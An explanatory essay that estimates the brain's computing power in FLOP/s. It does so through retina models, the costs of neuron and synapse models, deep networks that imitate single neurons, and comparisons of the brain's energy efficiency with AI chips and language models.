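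The extra arithmetic per update is harder to justify, because the researchers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to minimise computation. Every 10 milliseconds, the convolutional network filters 40 frames, although it already filtered 39 of them in the previous step. If each first-layer filter consisted of a centre and a surround, each with its own time course, as in the standard model of a ganglion cell, a program could filter only the newest frame, store the result and combine it with the earlier ones. This would take 2 × (225 + 40) = 530 multiply-and-add steps per unit instead of 9,000. With 2,500 cells sharing the network, the estimate for the retina would fall from 9 × 10¹² to about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The trained filters may not all have this form, but the example shows how much of the total can depend on programming choices.

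Carlsmith also compares the convolutional network with image classifiers. Some of these take in 20 times as many pixels, in colour, and use about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second, which is half of what the convolutional network uses. The classifiers also recognise objects, although they update less often.

The networks could also be too small. The correlation between the convolutional network's predictions and the retina's responses is 85% to 90% of the correlation between the retina's own responses to repeated showings. But when Baccus spoke to Open Philanthropy, his laboratory hadn't yet checked whether the network reproduced the correlations between neighbouring cells, and had hardly tested it in dim light. The correlation might also barely drop if a model missed something important, such as, in Baccus's example, a tiger in the bushes. Light adaptation, at least, should take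 little computation to add. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), a model with three variables gets it about 80% right.

Baccus and Meister both think that a working model of the retina could leave out dendrites and ion channels. Baccus suggests roughly one simple unit per cell, consisting of a filter and a threshold, or perhaps fewer. If each of Sarpeshkar's billion synapses takes one multiply-and-add step every 10 milliseconds, such a model needs

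10⁹ × 2 × 100 = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

This is probably a better guide than either extreme, though it inherits the doubts about the number of synapses.

### Smaller and newer models

Researchers have built retina models with far fewer parameters, but it isn't clear that they need much less arithmetic. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues, 2018), a model with two stages of filtering and a few thousand parameters predicted spikes 53% better than the classical one-stage model. However, the cells were responding to random flicker, and natural scenes are harder. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) says two-stage models work well for still images flashed on a screen, but suggests that models of moving natural scenes may need more layers. It describes deep networks as the most successful models so far.

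Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025), in *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, compared their own version of Baccus's convolutional network with small recurrent networks whose equations describe continuous change over time. These are the results for 27 salamander cells watching natural scenes:

| Model | Parameters | Correlation with real responses | Average error |
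|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 421,993 | 0.586 | 4.72 |
| Liquid time-constant network | 59,830 | 0.529 | 2.94 |

The smaller network was better at predicting how strongly a cell would fire, and the convolutional network was better at predicting when.

The sevenfold saving in parameters doesn't imply a sevenfold saving in FLOPs, because a model can lose most of its parameters and still need almost as many FLOPs to run. Across the three datasets that Dobek and colleagues used, the convolutional network gained 10,819 parameters with each extra ganglion cell. With 27 cells, these per-cell parameters make up about 70% of the total. But the network uses each of them only once per step, while it reuses the weights of its first-layer filters at more than a thousand positions. In Baccus's version, the output layer for 27 cells accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic.

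Engineers have also chosen simpler models for speed. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) runs a three-stage model on a chip with a small processor at each pixel. One stage adjusts to local contrast and another produces spikes. The model reproduces the behaviour of the retina's layers without simulating the chemistry of their cells. This is closer to Moravec's approach, although the output is still spikes.

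### From the retina to the brain

Estimating the brain from the retina requires a second number, the ratio between them. Carlsmith tried several:

| Basis | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the convolutional network's 10¹³ | From the recurrent network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
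| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Even the ratio of the masses is uncertain, because Moravec put the retina's mass at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4.

Moravec and Anders Sandberg argued about how to scale from the retina to the brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Sandberg preferred to count neurons, since the retina's tissue has a different structure and works under different constraints. He gave the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina 10⁸, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's figure for the brain might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his ratio lowers Moravec's figure, from 10¹⁴ to between 10¹² and 10¹³.

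Moravec answered that evolution can produce either two small neurons or one twice as large with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. A neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He conceded that the retina could do unusually much computation for its volume, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin and transparent, in which case his estimate for the brain would be too high. The estimate would be too low if better designs had evolved elsewhere in the brain, where tissue doesn't have to be thin or transparent.

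Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the result to 10¹⁴.

Neuron count seems the weakest basis for scaling from the retina to the brain. On Sarpeshkar's figures, the retina has about ten synapses per neuron, while a typical neuron in the brain has thousands, so scaling by neuron count gives too low a figure for the brain. Scaling by synapse count probably gives too high a figure, because many retinal cells release neurotransmitter continuously, while most synapses in the brain receive less than one spike a second. Energy use is consistent with this: the retina has at most a hundred-thousandth of the brain's synapses but uses about a four-thousandth as much energy, which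 is at least 25 times as much per synapse. But a good part of that energy keeps the rods running in the dark, so energy use isn't a very good measure of computation either.

The choice of basis changes the answer by a factor of up to 1,000, and the choice of retina model changes it by a factor of 100,000. Scaling up the one-unit-per-cell figure of 2 × 10¹¹ by energy use gives 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain. This is close to Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵, but the agreement is weak evidence because both calculations count synapses and allow one or two FLOP for each event.

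Carlsmith treats the results from the two networks, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as weak evidence that his component range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is too low. Open Philanthropy records that Meister would be sympathetic to using a scaled-up retina estimate as an upper limit for the brain. He expects machines to need less compute than that, partly because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single quantity. Baccus was less sure that cortical neurons would take the same amount of compute to model as retinal ones. Signals in the retina mostly flow one way, but the cortex has a lot of feedback, which might make exact spike timing more important. The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain.

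### How much does a brain estimate miss by leaving out the eye?

Adding one retina to a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s makes little difference on any of these figures:

| Estimate for one retina (FLOP/s) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ (Moravec) | 0.0001% |
| 10¹⁰ (Sarpeshkar) | 0.001% |
| 2 × 10¹¹ (one unit per cell) | 0.02% |
| 10¹³ (convolutional network) | 1% |
| 10¹⁴ (recurrent network) | 10% |

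Two eyes double these percentages.

The retina estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is based on a large network that predicts spikes, while the brain estimate of 10¹³, at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, counts one FLOP per synaptic event. Someone who favours the lower brain estimate could object that a retina would then need ten times as much computing power as a brain, but that comparison mixes two methods. If both are assigned the same FLOP/s per neuron, per synapse or per gram, only the ratio between them matters. With Carlsmith's ratios, one retina then adds between 0.0001% and 0.1% to the brain's total. For it to add 10%, the retina would have to do at least 100 times as much computation per neuron as the rest of the brain, which is possible but not required to explain the recordings.

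Artificial vision systems also do little of their computation in the first step. A vision transformer, a common design for image recognition, cuts a picture into small patches and passes them through a stack of layers. In the standard base version, each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. The first step turns these into 768 new numbers, which takes 768² multiply-and-add operations. Each of the 12 layers that follow takes about 12 × 768² operations per patch, plus a little more to compare the patches with each other. The first step therefore accounts for about 0.7% of the arithmetic. In the "huge" version, which has 32 wider layers, the share is about 0.1%.

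That first step does less than the retina, because it is a linear filter with no thresholds and the camera has already adjusted for the brightness of the scene. If the first full layer also counts as retinal work, the share in the base version rises to about 9%. By contrast, the first layer of Baccus's network does 95% of the arithmetic, because the network stops at the optic nerve and does not recognise objects.

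Preprocessing can save far more computation than it uses. If a program averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels in a picture before the vision transformer processes it, the averaging takes only four FLOPs for each new pixel in each colour. The picture then has a quarter as many patches, so the transformer's work falls by about three quarters. Similarly, if the retina uses a thousandth as much computation as the brain, it could still save the brain far more than that.

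A machine can get the same savings by running the same filter, provided its designers know which details the task doesn't need. Nobody has a good estimate of how much larger the visual brain would have to be if it received the photoreceptors' raw signals. Baccus points out that many operations once attributed to the cortex happen first in the retina, and perhaps only there.

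## How much computing does one neuron or synapse do?

Programs that predict when one neuron will fire use from 100 FLOP/s to 20 billion FLOP/s, depending on how closely they copy the cell. The highest figure comes from a neural network that imitates a single cell in a rat's cortex. Simulating a brain with 10¹¹ copies of that network would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate. Newer models of the same cell are about as accurate and use roughly a thousandth as much arithmetic.

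### Neuron models from cheap to expensive

A program that adds up synaptic events also has to work out when each neuron fires, which takes roughly as many neuron updates as there are synaptic events. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but an average synapse receives at most about one spike a second, while a program usually updates each neuron at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second.

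Carlsmith compares the cost of several neuron models. These are the three cheapest:

| Neuron model | FLOPs per time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 every 1 ms | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard unit of artificial neural networks. It outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It produces no spikes, so its output stands for a firing rate.

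Eugene Izhikevich's model does produce spikes, from two equations:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the cell's voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. The constants a and b differ between types of neuron. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, resets v and increases u. Updating the two variables takes 12 multiplications, additions and subtractions, and checking for a spike takes one more operation, for a total of 13.

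The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the currents through the membrane's channels, which requires exponentials and shorter time steps. Izhikevich claims his model can reproduce the same list of firing patterns with about a ninetieth of the computation. Carlsmith thinks running Hodgkin-Huxley for every neuron would be overkill, and uses it as the top of his range for firing.

How often the program does the calculation matters as much as which equations it uses. Sarpeshkar seems to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for only one millisecond per spike, which takes 1,200 FLOPs. At one spike per second, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain, a thousandth of the figure in the table. But some large networks of very simple neurons synchronise correctly only if the simulation uses steps of about 0.001 milliseconds, and a model that uses one-millisecond steps would need a thousand times as many FLOPs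 to run at that resolution.

### What a synapse costs

On top of the 40 FLOPs that Sarpeshkar allows for the time course of each synaptic event, he adds at least 10 for learning.

The 40 can shrink to about two if the program doesn't treat each synapse separately. Suppose every spike adds the synapse's weight to a current that then decays with time constant τ. If all the synapses on a neuron have the same τ, the program only needs to store their total current G. At each time step of length Δt it calculates

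G ← G × e^(−Δt/τ) + the weights of the synapses that just received a spike

The exponential is a constant, so this takes one multiplication per step for the whole neuron and one addition per synaptic event. A current that rises before it fades is the difference of two such totals, so it takes two additions per event and three FLOPs per neuron per step. With one-millisecond steps, the three FLOPs per neuron add up to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

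A program can keep one total of the input currents for the whole cell only if those currents simply add up. At synapses with NMDA receptors they don't, because the receptor lets little current through unless other inputs have already raised the voltage nearby. The program can then keep one total for each branch of the dendrites instead, but it needs extra steps to combine the branches.

Estimates for learning vary more, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. In a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on both sides of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, takes about as much computing as running the network. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, suggests that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses. Tuning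 them could take considerably more computing. Carlsmith guesses that 1 to 100 FLOPs per event is enough for learning, and counts this among his largest uncertainties.

Storing synaptic weights may be harder than computing with them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. Carlsmith mentions that Izhikevich simulated a brain whose synaptic weights would have needed 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step. The simulation therefore used extra operations only to make up for the missing memory.

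### Do dendrites act as separate units?

All three models in the table treat the neuron as a single point with one voltage. In a real neuron, different dendrites can have different voltages and produce their own spikes. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from live animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Dendrites might let a single neuron solve problems such as exclusive-or (XOR), in which the answer should be yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A neuron that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold can't solve XOR, because two inputs always give a larger total than one. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported dendritic spikes in human cortical neurons that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and get smaller as the input grows. A dendrite like this can respond to one input and hardly respond to two. *Augmenting learning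 in neuro-embodied systems through neurobiological first principles* (2024) describes a two-compartment model neuron that also solves XOR, which normally takes several layers of point neurons.

"Several layers" sounds expensive, but a computer can solve XOR in six FLOPs. If s is the sum of the two inputs, the expression

max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1)

equals 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 0 when both are on. The six operations are one addition, two subtractions, one multiplication and two comparisons with zero.

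Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project, made a more general argument that dendrites can't add very much. Take a point neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for the nonlinear step at the end. Its total is 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step:

| | Point neuron | Ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
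| Nonlinear steps in the branches | 0 | 100 |
| Adding the branches together | 0 | 10 |
| Final nonlinear step | 10 | 10 |
| Total FLOPs | 1,010 | 1,120 |

Dendrites form a tree, so there can't be more of these branch points than there are inputs. Even with 1,000 of them, the extra cost is only about 11 times the original one. (Spikes that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites complicate this, and one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith asked wasn't persuaded.)

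This neuron adds up all 1,000 inputs at every time step, while a component count includes only inputs that receive a spike. If each synapse receives one spike a second, the neuron receives about one per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would add 1,100 FLOPs each time and bring the total for the brain to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program that updated only the branch where a spike had just arrived might avoid most of these extra FLOPs.

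Two older results that Carlsmith lists suggest that a neuron needs few such units. Poirazi and colleagues found in 2003 that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in a detailed neuron model's output, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a detailed model the kind of input a neuron receives in a living brain, and predicted the model's voltage with more than 90% accuracy using a simple sum followed by one nonlinear step. Neither group tried to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, which is much harder.

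### A deep network that imitates one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) attempted that harder test in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They started with an existing computer model of a large pyramidal cell from the touch area of a rat's cortex. The model divides the dendrites into many small compartments, each with up to 12 kinds of ion channel, and solves thousands of equations to find the voltages.

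They sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded the voltage and the spikes at the cell body. Then they trained neural networks to predict both from the incoming spikes. Fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units worked. This type of network applies the same filters to a stretch of recent input at every millisecond.

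Carlsmith calculated the computation required from the filter sizes, and Beniaguev told him that the result looked about right. In the first layer, 128 units each receive 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps. The other six layers take 128 × 35 × 128 steps each, or 3.4 million together. The total is about 9 million steps, or 18 million FLOPs, for each millisecond of the neuron's activity.

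Beniaguev and colleagues' network explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. Its AUC for spikes was 0.991, which means it would rate a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one 99.1% of the time. This score is less impressive than it sounds because spikes are rare. For a cell that fires once a second, on average about nine of the 999 milliseconds without a spike would be rated higher than the one with the spike.

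Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. Without them, a network with a single layer of 128 units did equally well. In the simulation, the current through an NMDA receptor took 70 milliseconds to decay, compared with 3 milliseconds for the faster kind of receptor. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) compares dendrites rich in NMDA receptors to logical AND gates, because they respond strongly only when several inputs arrive together. Even so, four units were enough to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses. One of the four responded best when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

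The networks that worked in this study had five to seven layers of 128 units, or about 600 to 900 units in total. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a note from the researchers' own brain science centre, uses that range as the number of artificial neurons one real neuron is worth, and people often summarise the work by saying "hundreds". But Beniaguev and colleagues say that a much smaller network might do the same job, and they published their data so that others could look for one.

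### The same neuron with a thousandth of the arithmetic

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) fit the same data with much smaller models. The convolutional network has no memory, so every millisecond it filters the last 35 milliseconds of input again. The expressive leaky memory (ELM) neuron has about 20 memory units, whose contents fade at different rates. At each step, a small network uses the new input and the old memories to update the units.

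A second version, called Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a real branch might, and passes only the sums to the small network. This reduced the number of parameters from 53,000 to about 8,000.

In all these networks, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so the parameters give a rough count of FLOPs:

| Model of the rat neuron | Parameters | FLOPs per ms | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
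|---|---|---|---|
| Original biophysical model | – | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Standard recurrent network (LSTM) | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| ELM | 53,000 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 2 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The top row is Carlsmith's very loose guess. Even without it, the computation used to imitate the same cell fell by a factor of about a thousand in three years.

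The estimate can probably fall further. Spieler and colleagues found that a Branch-ELM with 5,329 parameters still met the target for predicting spikes. More than half of those parameters are synaptic weights, which need arithmetic only when a spike arrives. The small network inside the model has about 2,250 weights, so it takes about 4,500 FLOPs per millisecond. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would take 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

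Multiplying by 10¹¹ also assumes every neuron is as complex as this one. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have only about four dendrites each. If only the cortex's 16 billion neurons need this much computation, the total is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range.

Beniaguev and colleagues' result may also understate how complex neurons are. The cell they imitated was a rat's, although *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI* calls it human, and human cells seem to be harder to imitate. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks trained on a human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex were always less accurate than networks with the same number of layers trained on a rat neuron. The human cell has larger dendrites and steeper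 NMDA effects. The random input may also have made the rat cell look too simple, because dendrites behave least like a plain sum when neighbouring synapses are active together. The biophysical model may also leave out something that matters.

A neuron does more than sum its inputs and apply a threshold, even though smaller models can reproduce its output. Spieler and colleagues fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is close to a sum and a threshold, and its AUC was only 0.912. For a cell that fires once a second, that model would rate about 88 empty milliseconds above the one with the real spike, instead of nine. The ELM neuron also did much worse when they removed the nonlinear layer from its small network. So the dendrites do add something, and on current evidence a few thousand FLOPs per millisecond is enough to reproduce it.

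### Arithmetic that physics does for free

Sarpeshkar, who built the electronic cochlea, has a different reason for thinking that neurons compute a lot, which is that they get mathematical functions from their own physics, as analog circuits do. When two wires meet, their currents add, so an analog circuit can add two numbers with just a junction. Hundreds of synaptic currents add up in a dendrite the same way. A digital circuit needs around 200 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers. A capacitor adds up current over time, and the current through a transistor can rise exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a membrane's ion channels does.

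The drawback of analog computation is that a signal picks up a little noise at every step, whereas a digital circuit restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1. Averaging N copies of an analog signal reduces the noise only by a factor of √N. One more bit of precision requires half as much noise, which takes four times as many copies, so b more bits take 4ᵇ times as many. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes 4⁴ = 256 times as many copies of the analog circuit, while a digital adder only doubles in size and a digital multiplier roughly quadruples.

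Analog circuits are therefore more efficient at low precision and digital ones at high precision. Sarpeshkar thinks the best design combines them, splitting the computation among many imprecise analog parts and using digital signals to clean up the results. Neurons look like such a mixture, since dendrites sum their inputs in analog and spikes are all-or-nothing. Their precision is also in the range where analog is efficient. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, not far above the minimum of 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse.

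This explains well how neurons can run on little energy, but it doesn't justify many more FLOPs. If 1,000 currents flow together in a dendrite, a digital machine needs 1,000 additions, and an estimate based on counting components already includes those. Counting the FLOPs needed to simulate the physics may even overstate how many the task requires. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to multiply two numbers using logarithms, relying on the electrical properties of its dendrites and cell body. Simulating those properties would take a great many FLOPs, but a computer that only needs the product can calculate it with one.

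### Many noisy neurons for one number

A synaptic event can also be equivalent to less than one FLOP. In an artificial network, a connection multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a total, which takes two FLOPs. If that number corresponds to a firing rate, and a real neuron needs 20 spikes to convey the rate, each spike is equivalent to a tenth of a FLOP.

Averaging over many neurons reduces the figure further. Suppose a neuron fires at random, 10 times a second on average. In a tenth of a second it fires once, give or take one spike, which says very little about its rate. A group of 100 such neurons fires 100 times, give or take 10, so the group conveys the rate to within about 10%. If each of them connects to all 100 neurons in a second group, the synapses between the groups receive

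100 neurons × 10 spikes per second × 100 connections = 100,000 events per second

A machine could store the same quantity as one number and update it ten times a second, with a multiplication and an addition each time. That takes 20 FLOP/s, or 0.0002 FLOPs per synaptic event.

Real groups of neurons usually carry more than one quantity, but often far fewer than they have neurons. When researchers record many neurons at once, a handful of patterns of joint activity can often account for most of the group's activity. In the simplest case, where each group affects the next one linearly, connecting two groups of 1,000 neurons takes a million weights. If each group's activity varies along only 10 dimensions, 10 × 10 = 100 weights are enough to compute the same effect.

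The real saving is probably much smaller than 10,000-fold, because neurons aren't linear and a group may need many cells to calculate a complicated function of a few variables. Low dimensionality may also be partly an artefact of the experiments. Carlsmith reports that the tasks neuroscientists give animals tend to be very simple, often a choice between two options. An animal that only has to choose between left and right has little need for complicated neural activity.

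The exact spikes may not matter much for another reason. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Random events shift spikes in a real brain all the time, yet it keeps working. So a model that gets every spike right to the millisecond probably does more than the task requires, at least where the brain relies on firing rates. Some systems, such as the one barn owls use to locate sounds, do depend on precise timing.

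### Counting a chip's transistors

Counting parts overestimates a chip's computing power, just as it does a pocket calculator's. Nvidia's V100, a processor from 2017, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at a little over 10⁹ clock cycles per second. If a neuroscientist who had never seen a computer assumed one FLOP per transistor per cycle, they would estimate about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less.

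One FLOP per transistor is a generous estimate because it takes thousands of transistors to multiply two numbers, and many of a chip's other transistors store data, move it around or sit idle.

The ratio of 200,000 doesn't apply to brains. Dividing the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second by 200,000 gives 5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which is less than Moravec's estimate for a single retina. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole multiplier, and examining the parts may not tell us. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a simple 1970s microprocessor, the 6502. Although they could observe and change anything in the simulation, the methods didn't give them a meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

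### How to find out whether the complexity is useful

Like the camera lens, a hurricane takes a lot of computing to simulate, but Carlsmith notes that this doesn't mean you could use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's work.

Some of the experts Carlsmith spoke to thought that a neuron's limited inputs and outputs limit how much it can compute. It might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and send out about 10. But a small input can require an enormous calculation. Factoring one 800-bit number took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, but the limit on bits alone doesn't rule out a large amount of computation.

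Beniaguev and colleagues suggest a direct test, which is to teach a cortical neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out a lot of useful computation. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it would work. Beniaguev and colleagues also note that training an artificial network changes the weights in all its layers, whereas in their picture a neuron can learn only by changing its synapses, which correspond to the first layer, because the cell's physics fixes the other layers. A neuron could therefore be as hard to imitate as a deep network but able to learn only a small part of what the network can.

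Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell to sort 100, 1,000 or 2,000 patterns into two classes. It did about as well as a perceptron, which is just a weighted sum and a threshold. That is what you'd expect if most of the computation in the simulation isn't useful work. But they used the perceptron's learning rule, which isn't designed to exploit dendrites, so the cell might do better with a rule that is.

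A single ELM neuron can do much more than sort patterns. Spieler and colleagues tested one on Pathfinder-X, in which it received a 128 × 128 image one pixel at a time and had to determine whether a path connected two dots. It was right 77% of the time, while guessing gives 50% and a standard transformer failed completely. But this neuron had about 100,000 parameters, many more than it takes to imitate the rat cell, and the training method could adjust all of them. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this result about what real neurons can learn.

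A fairer experiment would compare whole networks. Researchers would train a network of elaborate neurons on a task, then look for the network of simple units that does the task equally well with the fewest FLOP/s. If the simple network needs far fewer FLOP/s than the elaborate one, most of the elaborate neurons' arithmetic was unnecessary for the task. If it needs as many or more, the complexity was justified.

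*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds networks of ELM neurons with a fixed total number of parameters, which can be divided among many simple neurons or fewer elaborate ones. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same kind of network and changes only which inputs each neuron receives. According to its title, the benefit of wiring that follows the layout of the senses depends on how elaborate the neurons are. A neuron tested alone, with random connections, might therefore look less useful than it would be in a network wired this way.

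Even a clear result from artificial networks would not show what real neurons do. Testing that would require replacing a neuron in a working brain with a simple model that receives the same input, then checking whether the animal still performs and learns as well as before. Nobody can do this yet, because we can't record from all of a neuron's synapses at once.

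## Is the brain more energy-efficient than a chip?

The energy a task takes is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations, and the brain could use less energy per operation than a chip but need more operations. People often cite the brain's 20 watts as evidence that it computes far more efficiently than any machine, but that figure alone gives neither quantity. The best AI chips of 2026 perform about as many arithmetic operations per joule as the brain has synaptic events per joule. Language models seem to need less energy than people do to produce a word, because they use far fewer operations.

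### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimated the brain's efficiency from its number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), its average firing rate (0.7 spikes per second) and its power:

10¹⁴ × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹²

10¹⁵ × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹³

The brain produces 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with a survey of 170 AI accelerators, the processors and systems that companies build to run neural networks. Most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed that figure. He thought the gap might close over the next decade.

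The newest hardware is already within the range of estimates for the brain's energy efficiency. For a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, NVIDIA lists 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, or 20 trillion FLOPs per joule. The power comes to 2,500 watts per chip, so it presumably covers networking and cooling too.

The brain's figure also depends on the firing rate. If the whole brain fired at the cortex's average of 0.16 spikes per second, from Lennie's energy budget in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), its figure would fall by a factor of more than four:

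| | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, 0.7 spikes per second | 3.5 to 35 |
| Brain, 0.16 spikes per second | 0.8 to 8 |
| Rubin data centre, 4-bit | 20 |
| Rubin data centre, 8-bit | 7 |
| Rubin data centre, 16-bit | 1.6 |

The chip figures are peak rates, which real programs rarely reach, while the brain's are averages.

The table also counts one synaptic event as one FLOP, the choice that favors the brain least. At 100 FLOPs per event, the top of Carlsmith's range, the first row would be 350 to 3,500, far above any chip. His central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 50 trillion FLOPs per joule, two and a half times Rubin's best figure. If the usual counts are too low, then the brain is further ahead on energy efficiency, but the comparison can't show which count is right.

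Operations per joule also don't show how much useful work a machine does. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), a Rubin chip is five times as fast as its predecessor at 4-bit arithmetic. But Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) reports that Rubin systems did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation when running AI agents. Faster arithmetic explains at most a factor of five, so the rest must come from things like moving data with less energy and keeping the chips busy.

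### Six joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp also compared energy per word. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses

20 joules per second ÷ 3.33 words per second = 6 joules per word

A slow speaker at 100 words a minute uses 12 joules per word, and a fast one at 300 uses 4. He compared these figures with public measurements of 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips. These models produce text in pieces called tokens, and he assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

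Most chips get fewer operations from a joule than the brain does, so the models must be using fewer operations. The brain has 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events in the time it takes to say a word, by Olin-Ammentorp's figures. A model with 100 billion parameters uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per word, which is 50 to 500 times fewer than the brain's synaptic events.

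While a person talks, their brain also uses energy for seeing, hearing, balance and breathing. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this energy belongs in the total because these processes aren't optional. That is reasonable if we want the energy needed to keep a speaker running, but less so if we want the energy needed for speech itself. Lennie notes that normal changes in mental activity don't alter the brain's total energy use, so the extra energy for speech may be very small. If talking added one watt, each word would take 0.3 joules. We could also count the whole body's energy, since a brain can't run without a body. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), so a word would then take 30 joules. The human figure can therefore vary by a factor of 100 depending on what we count, even if we agree on the biology.

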